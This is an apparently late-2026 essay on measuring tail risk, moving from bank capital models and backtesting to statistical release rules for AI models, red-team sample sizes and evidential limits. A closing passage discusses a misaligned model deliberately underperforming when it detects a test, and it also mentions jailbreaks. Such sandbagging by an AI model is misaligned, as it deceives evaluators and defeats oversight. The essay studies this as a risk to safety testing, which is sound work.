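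Real banks did not know the shape of the severity distribution, and they modelled it in very different ways. In the survey, 31% of banks fitted one distribution to all their data, and 29% joined separate distributions for ordinary and extreme losses. For the tail, some used a generalized Pareto distribution and others a log-normal or a Weibull. Banks used anywhere from one to more than 3,000 loss categories. The Basel Committee warned that the choice of distribution and the method of fitting it could each change capital significantly. According to *Basel op risk modelling blow shifts focus to Pillar 2*, a comment piece on the trade site Risk.net, capital figures also fluctuated widely from quarter to quarter at the same bank.

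The Federal Reserve considered extreme losses the most informative data and told examiners to look closely at any bank that left them out, so banks could not simply discard their largest losses to stabilise the estimate. It generally accepted treating losses with a common cause as a single event. Testers can do the same with a family of paraphrased prompts.

### Why the Basel Committee withdrew the models

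In March 2016, the Basel Committee's *Standardised Measurement Approach for operational risk* proposed removing the AMA. The Committee had found that the models' complexity and the wide range of modelling practices made capital requirements more variable and eroded confidence in them. The final decision followed in December 2017. PwC's *Operational risk* adds that the financial crisis had caused some firms operational losses that their capital did not cover, and had shown how hard it was to model losses from misconduct.

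In the 2008 exercise, the typical AMA bank held operational-risk capital equal to 10.8% of its gross income, compared with 15% under the simplest standard formula. Yet AMA banks reported large losses more often than other banks did, even relative to their size. This may have been an early sign that the models were too lenient, or AMA banks might have recorded their losses more completely, as the Basel Committee suggested.

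Actual losses gave little evidence about which of these explanations was right. If a bank really had a 1% chance each year of exceeding its "one-in-1,000-year" loss, it would still have a 90% chance of going ten years without doing so.

The replacement is a standard formula that combines figures from a bank's accounts with its past losses. Critics argued that this formula was itself unstable and insensitive to risk, and that the Committee should have standardised the models instead. The AMA also had practical benefits. Banks made considerable progress in collecting loss data in the years before the 2008 exercise, and under the rules, they were to rely more on scenarios when heavy tails and scarce losses made the statistics unreliable.

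Banks still had other uses for the models. *Op risk modelling to survive move to SMA*, also from Risk.net, reported that banks would reuse them for Pillar 2, the additional capital that supervisors set for individual banks. *Risk measurement modelling beyond AMA* (2024), from the industry association ORX, found that many banks wanted to adapt them for everyday risk management. A model can be useful for these purposes even if its results are not comparable enough between banks to set a legal minimum for capital.

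### From VaR to expected shortfall

Banks with internal models used to calculate VaR for trading losses at level 0.99. The newer rules use CVaR, which regulators call expected shortfall, at level 0.975. *Expected shortfall estimation and capital coverage under overlapping scenarios* (Aichele, Cialenco and colleagues, 2026) explains that the change reflects concern after the 2008 crisis about the size of extreme losses.

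VaR does not measure the size of losses beyond it, as the first worked example showed. A combined portfolio's VaR can also exceed the sum of its parts' VaRs. Suppose a loan has a 0.9% chance of losing €100 and otherwise loses nothing. Its VaR at level 0.99 is zero. Two such independent loans have a 1.8% chance of at least one loss, so their combined VaR at the same level is €100. CVaR at level 0.975 is €36 for one loan and €72 for both. The CVaR of a combined portfolio never exceeds the sum of its parts' CVaRs.

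Regulators matched the levels of the old measure, VaR, and the new one, CVaR, so that capital would barely change if losses followed a normal distribution. In that case, VaR at level 0.99 is 2.33 standard deviations and CVaR at level 0.975 is 2.34. For a Pareto tail with $a$ = 3, CVaR is about 11% higher than VaR at these levels.

That exponent is realistic for trading. In data on large European banks' daily trading results, the average estimate of $\xi$ was close to 1/3, which corresponds to $a$ = 3. CVaR is much easier to estimate for trading than for operational losses with $a$ near 1, where it might be infinite.

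VaR is usually easier to estimate when tails are heavy, and anyone can check it by counting how often losses exceed it. In simulations by Aichele and colleagues, though, CVaR estimates usually had a smaller root-mean-square error relative to the true value than VaR estimates. The comparison used each measure's regulatory level, so CVaR estimates drew on about six observations and VaR estimates on two or three. The CVaR estimates were still more often too low.

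### Testing the estimates against outcomes

Backtesting compares each day's risk estimate with what the bank then gained or lost. The standard regulatory test counts the days in a 250-day trading year on which the loss exceeded the one-day VaR at level 0.99. A correct model should have about 2.5 such breaches. *Estimating and Backtesting Risk Under Heavy Tails* (Pitera and Schmidt, 2020) describes the test's three zones: green for up to four breaches, yellow for five to nine, and red for ten or more. Poor results can raise a multiplier on the bank's required capital.

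The test is weak over a single year. If breaches are independent, a correct model has about an 11% chance of leaving the green zone, and a model whose VaR is exceeded twice as often as it should be has a 44% chance of staying in it. Another year adds 250 outcomes, which makes a persistent error easier to find.

Regulators kept this VaR test when they began basing capital requirements on CVaR. The test counts breaches but does not measure their size, so a model can pass while badly underestimating CVaR. European rules also require a direct test of CVaR but do not prescribe a method. European Central Bank supervisors check the ratio of CVaR at level 0.975 to VaR at level 0.99, with a reference minimum of 0.9.

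Pitera and Schmidt found that plug-in estimates of both measures tend to be too low, even when the data are independent and light-tailed. They judge an estimate by the risk that remains after a bank sets aside the estimated amount. If the bank estimates a normal distribution's mean and spread from past results, setting aside the usual 2.33 estimated standard deviations does not fully cover the risk, because those estimates are uncertain. The underestimation is worse with heavy tails, small samples and changing volatility.

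### The October 2026 study

Overlapping data make this underestimation worse. The capital rules start from losses over ten days, but banks often have only one year of relevant daily data, so they calculate the result for days 1 to 10, then days 2 to 11, and so on. This yields 250 ten-day results, but neighbouring ones share nine days. For normally distributed returns, Aichele and colleagues found that a plug-in CVaR calculated from 250 such results had the same variance as one calculated from about 57 independent results.

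The loss of information also biases the estimate downwards. The plug-in CVaR is the minimum of the CVaR formula over all candidate values of VaR. Minimizing over a noisy sample gives a result that is too low on average, and the bias grows with the noise. In the simulations with normal returns, the plug-in estimate was 1.4% too low on average with independent daily data and 6.7% too low with overlapping data. With a generalized Pareto distribution and $\xi$ = 1/3, the median bias across six estimators was about 19% with overlapping data.

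The study then used market data on twelve series, including interest rates, currencies and commodities, and on 99 share portfolios. For each day, it estimated capital from the previous 250 results and compared it with the loss that followed. It then found the share of worst outcomes whose average loss the capital just covered. That share should be 2.5%, and a larger share means that the bank holds too little capital. The results below are medians over the twelve series:

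| Estimate | Target | One-day results | Overlapping ten-day results |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR, plug-in estimate | 2.5% | 4.0% | 8.0% |
| CVaR, most conservative of six estimators | 2.5% | 3.2% | 7.2% |
| VaR, share of losses above the estimate | 1% | 1.1% | 2.4% |

If outcomes were normally distributed, a fixed amount of capital that just covered the worst 8% of them would be about 20% too small. The regulatory VaR test could miss this problem because it uses one-day results, where the breach rate was 1.1%. The ratio of CVaR to VaR also barely moved, because overlap lowers both estimates. Comparing banks would not help if most use similar methods. In a 2024 exercise, 71% of the banks that reported their VaR method relied on historical simulation.

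The simulations with normal returns isolate the effect of overlap and show error in the same direction as the market results, which are also affected by the different distributions of one-day and ten-day returns. The study tests only the basic estimate. Actual capital requirements add safeguards, including a multiplier, averaging over time and calibration to a period of financial stress.

### What banks have that AI developers lack

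Bank regulators had millions of recorded losses in euros and still could not get comparable estimates of the once-in-1,000-years loss. AI developers have few observed catastrophes, and most of their severity data are judges' scores. Their advantage over banks is that they can run the same model millions of times before release, which produces far more outputs than a bank has trading days. But they have no record of how much harm each output would cause in the world.

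Banks can also check a trading model's estimates against a new outcome every day. If the estimates prove too low, supervisors can raise the multiplier, demand more capital or withdraw permission to use the model. The bank's capital covers at least some of the losses in the meantime. A release threshold for an AI model provides no such reserve to pay for harm if the estimate was wrong. A developer can restrict an AI model that runs on its own servers, perhaps only after serious harm, but cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded.

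## What release rule could these estimates support?

Red-team estimates can support a limit on how often a model produces outputs above a fixed severity. Such a limit is practical with plain sampling for rates down to roughly one in 10,000. A limit on CVaR also requires someone to supply a maximum loss. As of late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI set neither kind of limit for catastrophic harm. They decide whether to release a model mainly by judging what it can do and whether its safeguards are strong enough.

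### What release decisions rest on in late 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. For each, it recommends that developers make "a strong argument" that their models will not lead to catastrophe. Anthropic writes that it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a risk threshold. Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report, which must explain whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. The chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" make the final decision. If the case depends heavily on other developers' models posing similar risks, the board and an oversight trust must also approve. This version took effect in July 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as the latest in December.

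The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that "expected harm from known misalignment is low" and that unknown severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is "very unlikely". Expected harm is a mean, but both ratings are in words rather than numbers.

OpenAI uses two capability levels. A model at the High level could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI requires safeguards for it. A model at the Critical level could open new routes. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm numerically but sets no limit on its probability. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI announced Astra, the first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI had concluded that, with the right tools and access, Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance.

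Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also ties safeguards to capability levels. According to Barnett and Thiergart, its first version relied on a "safety buffer", a gap between the first warning signs and the dangerous capability.

Regulation in California, New York and the EU built on company frameworks like these, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish the thresholds they use, but sets no limit on the probability of catastrophe. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in 2025, calls for developers who sign it to estimate the probability and severity of harm. The estimate can be in words, a score or a probability distribution, so the Code permits a numerical rule without requiring one.

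The harm definitions differ widely:

| Document | Harm it is concerned with |
|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from one incident |
| New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025 | at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage |
| OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* | thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage |
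| Anthropic's policy, for novel chemical and biological weapons | consequences comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19 |

(Later amendments brought the RAISE Act closer to California's law.)

These definitions give a severity line that a statistical rule could use. They don't say how often a model may cross it.

### What a bare CVaR cutoff does

Suppose one output in 1,000 causes a loss $L$ and the rest cause none. At $q$ = 0.99, these harmful outputs make up a tenth of the worst 1%, so the true CVaR is 0.1$L$. A regulator allows release if the plug-in CVaR from 1,000 outputs is below 0.05$L$. The model should fail, because its true CVaR is twice the limit.

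The plug-in CVaR is the average of the ten largest severities. It is zero if the test contains no losses, 0.1$L$ if it contains one, and 0.2$L$ if it contains two. The model therefore passes whenever the test contains no losses, which happens 37% of the time. Two independent tests give opposite decisions 46% of the time.

Any limit from 0.001$L$ to 0.099$L$ would pass the model after a test with no losses and fail it after a test with one. The regulator's rule therefore in effect allows no failures in 1,000 outputs, although it appears to measure the tail.

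Larger tests help. The next table compares this model with a safer one that causes a loss once in 10,000 outputs and has a CVaR of 0.01$L$.

| Outputs tested | Dangerous model passes | Safer model passes | Two tests of the dangerous model disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 37% | 90% | 46% |
| 3,000 | 20% | 96% | 32% |
| 10,000 | 3% | 99.6% | 6% |

The rule works fairly well at 10,000 outputs because the dangerous model produces about ten losses per test. If losses were ten times rarer and ten times larger, the true CVaR would be the same, but the test would again miss every loss 37% of the time. A median over blocks would be no better, since it would nearly always be zero here.

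### Four possible rules

A regulator could use a point estimate, as above, or one of three alternatives. The sample sizes below are for the same example, with a CVaR limit of 0.05$L$. If no loss can exceed $L$, that limit allows one loss in 2,000 outputs.

| Rule for release | Main assumption | Outputs needed in the example | Main error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated CVaR is below the limit | the test contains enough of the tail | about 10,000 to pass the dangerous model only 3% of the time | passes models whose worst outputs the test missed |
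| Upper confidence bound on CVaR is below the limit | a known maximum loss | about 6,000, all harmless, if the maximum is $L$ | blocks many safe models, or passes dangerous ones if the true maximum is higher |
| Upper confidence bound on the exceedance probability is below a limit | a judge who can tell which outputs exceed the line | about 6,000, all harmless, for a limit of one in 2,000 | ignores how far outputs exceed the line |
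| Model withstands a list of stress scenarios | the list covers what attackers will try | no fixed number | misses attacks that are not on the list |

The first three rules also assume independent outputs that represent the reference distribution.

#### An upper bound on CVaR

An upper bound on CVaR is valid only under an assumption about the tail, so the second rule must assume a maximum loss. If that maximum is $L$, 5,990 outputs, all harmless, are enough to conclude with 95% confidence that CVaR is below 0.05$L$. If the maximum is 1,000$L$, the same conclusion requires about six million harmless outputs.

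The rule also blocks many models that should pass. The safer model, which averages one loss per 10,000 outputs, would produce at least one loss in 5,990 outputs about 45% of the time. A better version tests about 15,500 outputs and allows up to three losses. It has a 5% chance of passing a model exactly at the limit and a 93% chance of passing the safer model.

#### A bound on the exceedance probability

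The third rule counts how many outputs exceed a fixed severity, so it works however heavy the tail is. Kaur calculates that if a test of 520 prompts, the size of the public benchmark AdvBench, produces no harmful outputs, the 95% upper bound on the rate of harmful outputs is 0.57%, or one in 174. With 2,100 prompts, the size of the largest of the eight test suites Kaur compares, the bound falls to 0.14%.

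Kaur also asks how many trials are needed to keep false certification below 5%. A model is falsely certified when it has an unacceptable rate of harm but passes because it produces no harmful outputs in the test.

| Unacceptable rate of harm | Harmless trials needed | False certification with 520 trials |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 0.5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 59% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 95% |
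| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 99.5% |

Seven of the eight existing benchmark suites have at least 299 prompts, so they are large enough to test for common harms. None of the eight is large enough to test for harms that occur at a rate of one in 1,000.

A rule that requires a new model to be safer than its predecessor would need more data than a rule that caps the new model's harm rate. Showing that one model's rate is below 1% takes 299 prompts with no harmful responses. Detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5% with 80% probability takes about 3,700 prompts per model.

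The severity line matters as much as the permitted rate of crossing it. If losses follow a power law with $a$ = 0.7, as in some estimates for cyber losses, moving the line from $1 billion to $100 billion makes crossings 25 times rarer. Two models that cross a line equally often can still differ greatly in how severe the harm is when they cross it. With a Pareto tail, the average severity above the line is three times the line at $a$ = 1.5 and eleven times at $a$ = 1.1. A regulator could set several lines, with lower permitted rates at higher severities, but each tenfold reduction in the permitted rate requires ten times as many trials.

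For catastrophic harm, even one in 100,000 is far too high a rate for a widely used model. At a billion queries a day, keeping the expected number of catastrophic outputs below one per year requires a rate below about three in a trillion. Confirming such a rate by plain sampling would take about 1.1 trillion harmless outputs. Importance sampling could reduce this number, but only for kinds of failure that testers know how to reach.

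#### Stress scenarios

Developers' current rules for misuse are closest to the fourth option. Testers might check whether a biology student using the best known jailbreak could get working help with a weapon, and the developer would release the model only if its safeguards prevent this. The developer doesn't have to estimate how often such a student will appear.

Barnett and Thiergart argue that for such a rule to work, testers must be better than attackers at finding dangerous uses. Developers can give testers advantages that attackers lack, such as permission to fine-tune the model or access to versions without safety training. Attackers gain the same advantages if they steal the model's weights or the developer publishes them. Barnett and Thiergart think testers can probably outperform amateurs but may not match a state.

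Scenarios can also be too easy for the model. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before release. Mythos 5 solved some that no public model had solved in METR's tests, and METR could not set an upper limit on its abilities from these tasks alone. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, partly because it made poor choices in an open-ended research task.

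A release rule based on stress scenarios can block a model over an attack that nobody would attempt. The scenarios also contain no probabilities, so they can't be used to weigh a small chance of a terrible outcome against a larger chance of a moderate one.

### How much can a clean test prove?

A harmless test result should change a regulator's mind only if an unsafe model would probably have produced a different result. Kaur measures this with the likelihood ratio, the chance of the result if the model is unsafe divided by its chance if the model is acceptable. For no harms in $n$ independent trials, it is

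$$\Lambda=\left(\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0}\right)^n,$$

where $p_1$ is the harm rate of an unsafe model and $p_0$ that of an acceptable one. Multiplying the odds that the model is unsafe by $\Lambda$ gives the odds after the test.

Kaur's "evidential ceiling" is the largest factor by which one result can change these odds within a given budget. In the direction of safety, a benchmark reaches its ceiling when it finds no harm. With 520 prompts, and an acceptable rate half the unsafe one, the odds change as follows:

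| Unsafe rate | Acceptable rate | No harms in 520 prompts | One harm in 520 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | odds of unsafe fall 14-fold | odds fall 6.8-fold |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | odds fall 1.3-fold | odds rise 1.5-fold |
| 0.01% | 0.005% | odds fall 1.03-fold | odds rise 1.9-fold |

In the first row, a test with exactly one harmful output is evidence of safety, because an unsafe model would produce about five on average and an acceptable one between two and three. In the last row, a test with no harmful outputs provides almost no evidence. When the unsafe rate is about one in 750, a test with no harmful outputs is as strong evidence that the model is acceptable as a test with one is that the model is unsafe.

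Kaur takes 100,000 trials as a practical maximum. With that many trials, a test that finds no harm can halve the odds that the model is unsafe only if the unsafe rate is above about 1.4 in 100,000. Below that rate, Kaur recommends that developers stop building larger benchmarks and use other evidence.

Using a stricter judge can partly overcome this limit. If the judge also counts borderline answers as harmful, recorded harms become more common and a smaller test is enough. But the test then measures the rate of borderline answers, and a regulator would need separate evidence that models with fewer of them also cause fewer catastrophes.

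#### Campaigns that separate safe models from unsafe ones

A skilled campaign can provide much more evidence than a fixed list of prompts. In the earlier example, a procedure succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, so one failed campaign cuts the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of 9. Kaur calculates that a fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 harmless responses to match this if unsafe models respond harmfully to 0.1% of prompts and acceptable models to 0.05%. Three independent failed campaigns cut the odds by a factor of 729.

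This evidence comes from the gap between the two rates. Kaur therefore objects to judging a procedure by its attack success rate, which normally measures only how often the procedure succeeds, not how well it separates safe models from unsafe ones.

Kaur chose the 90% and 10% rates to illustrate the calculation, and measuring actual rates takes work. Suppose testers run ten campaigns against models known to be unsafe and all succeed, then ten against models known to be acceptable and all fail. The success rate is then at least 74% against unsafe models and at most 26% against acceptable ones, each with 95% confidence. At those bounds, one failed campaign against a new model cuts the odds that it is unsafe only 2.9-fold, and it takes five failed campaigns to cut them 100-fold. That is still far fewer than the tens of thousands of prompts in the earlier table. The harder problem is finding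 acceptable models for the comparison, because nobody can be sure that a model lacks a dangerous ability.

### How the costs of error set the evidence required

A 95% confidence level is a convention. Kaur derives the required evidence from the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let $C_R$ be the cost of releasing an unsafe model and $C_D$ the cost of needlessly delaying an acceptable one. Release has the lower expected cost if

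$$P(\text{unsafe}\mid\text{test})\,C_R \le P(\text{acceptable}\mid\text{test})\,C_D.$$

Dividing both sides by $P(\text{acceptable}\mid\text{test})\,C_R$ shows that the odds of the model being unsafe must be at most $C_D/C_R$. Those odds equal $O\Lambda$, where $O$ is the odds before the test. If $R = C_R/C_D$, release is justified when

$$\Lambda \le \frac{1}{R\,O}.$$

Suppose a wrong release is 100 times as bad as a needless delay, and the regulator starts with even odds that the model is unsafe. To justify release, the test must cut those odds 100-fold. If the acceptable rate of harm is half the unsafe rate, that takes 915 harmless trials for an unsafe rate of 1%, 9,204 for 0.1% and 92,097 for 0.01%.

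The usual 5% limit on false certification is weaker than this. After 29,956 harmless trials, a regulator who initially considered harm rates of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 20,000 equally likely should still assign an 18% chance to the higher, unsafe rate.

With samples this large, a release rule that requires zero harms would block nearly every acceptable model. An acceptable model that causes one harm in 20,000 outputs would average between four and five harms in 92,097 trials and would finish with none only 1% of the time.

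Testers can solve this by counting harmful outputs and continuing the test. With these two rates, each harmful output doubles the odds that the model is unsafe, and about 13,900 harmless outputs halve them again. If the testers stop and approve the model once the odds have fallen 100-fold, an unsafe model has at most a 1% chance of ever passing. An acceptable model eventually passes, but this takes about 300,000 outputs on average. These figures assume that the model has one of the two rates and that outputs are independent.

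#### What if the cost of a wrong release is heavy-tailed?

The cost ratio $R$ depends on the average harm from an unsafe model, which testers struggle to estimate when losses have a heavy tail. But the required number of trials grows only with the logarithm of $R$. If a higher cap on losses raised $R$ from 100 to 800, the number of trials would rise by only 45%. Regulators who disagree about the tail could therefore still roughly agree on how much testing to require.

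The starting odds have a similarly modest effect on the number of harmless trials needed. Someone who thinks one model in ten is unsafe needs about 48,000, compared with 92,000 for someone who starts at even odds.

The number of trials is much more sensitive to the harm rate that the regulator considers unsafe. A rate ten times lower takes ten times as many trials. If the mean loss is infinite, no finite test can justify release under this formula unless the regulator specifies a maximum loss.

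Kaur's formula also treats release as a yes-or-no choice. A developer can instead release a model to a few customers first, or limit what it may do. Either step reduces $C_R$ and therefore the evidence required.

### The case for a numerical threshold

The main arguments for a numerical release rule are consistency and accountability. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may differ greatly in what they consider a good risk assessment. A published limit on the rate of outputs above a stated severity, measured with a fixed reference distribution and judge, would hold every developer to the same standard. Each developer would also have to commit to the limit before seeing the results.

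Risk ratings given in words are hard to check. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as "very low". METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this rating. In August, after cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic raised its rating of a different risk from "very low" to "low", according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). This was the risk that a misaligned model could tamper with an organisation's systems or decisions. A reader can't tell from these ratings whether the estimated risk doubled or rose a hundredfold.

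### The case against

Applying a numerical threshold still requires judgement. Anthropic's policy already has one for automated research, which a model passes if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI-driven research doubles the pace of AI progress. People with good access to the evidence still found it hard to say when Anthropic had passed this threshold. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that it had not. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. On November 10, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that one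 day earlier Anthropic had published a system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 in which it did not consider that model to have met the threshold. The two statements can both be true, because one concerns a single model and the other concerns the company's overall progress.

Developers can also influence an estimate through their choice of prompts, judge and severity scale. In the repetition test described earlier, the same model failed a 1% limit with one set of prompts and passed it with another. A regulator would have to set all of these choices, which would give developers a reason to train models to do well on that specific test. Bank regulators prescribed the confidence level and still could not compare the resulting capital figures.

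A threshold binds a developer only if the developer can't change it. GovAI notes that Anthropic originally promised to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time. Anthropic's 2026 policy separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, because a company that pauses alone might leave the field to less careful rivals. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI began rewriting its framework after Astra approached the Critical level. Qualitative rules are as easy to rewrite as numerical thresholds, so these cases support putting thresholds in law or in the hands of an outside body.

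Barnett and Thiergart's objection is harder to answer. They argue that failing to find a dangerous ability is weak evidence that it is absent, and that a misaligned model might deliberately underperform when it detects a test. In that case, 300,000 harmless outputs could all reflect a single decision to behave well, and Kaur accepts that they would provide much less evidence than 300,000 independent trials.

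These objections apply mainly to using an estimate to approve a release. They are weaker against using one to block a release, because a confirmed harmful output is real however the testers found it. A regulator could therefore refuse any model whose tests show, with 95% confidence, that its rate of severe outputs is above the limit. For common harms, a low measured rate could also count in favour of release. For catastrophic harms, the developer would need to show that the model withstands skilled red-team campaigns that reliably succeed against unsafe models, and that enforced limits on access or spending would cap the damage if those campaigns missed a weakness.
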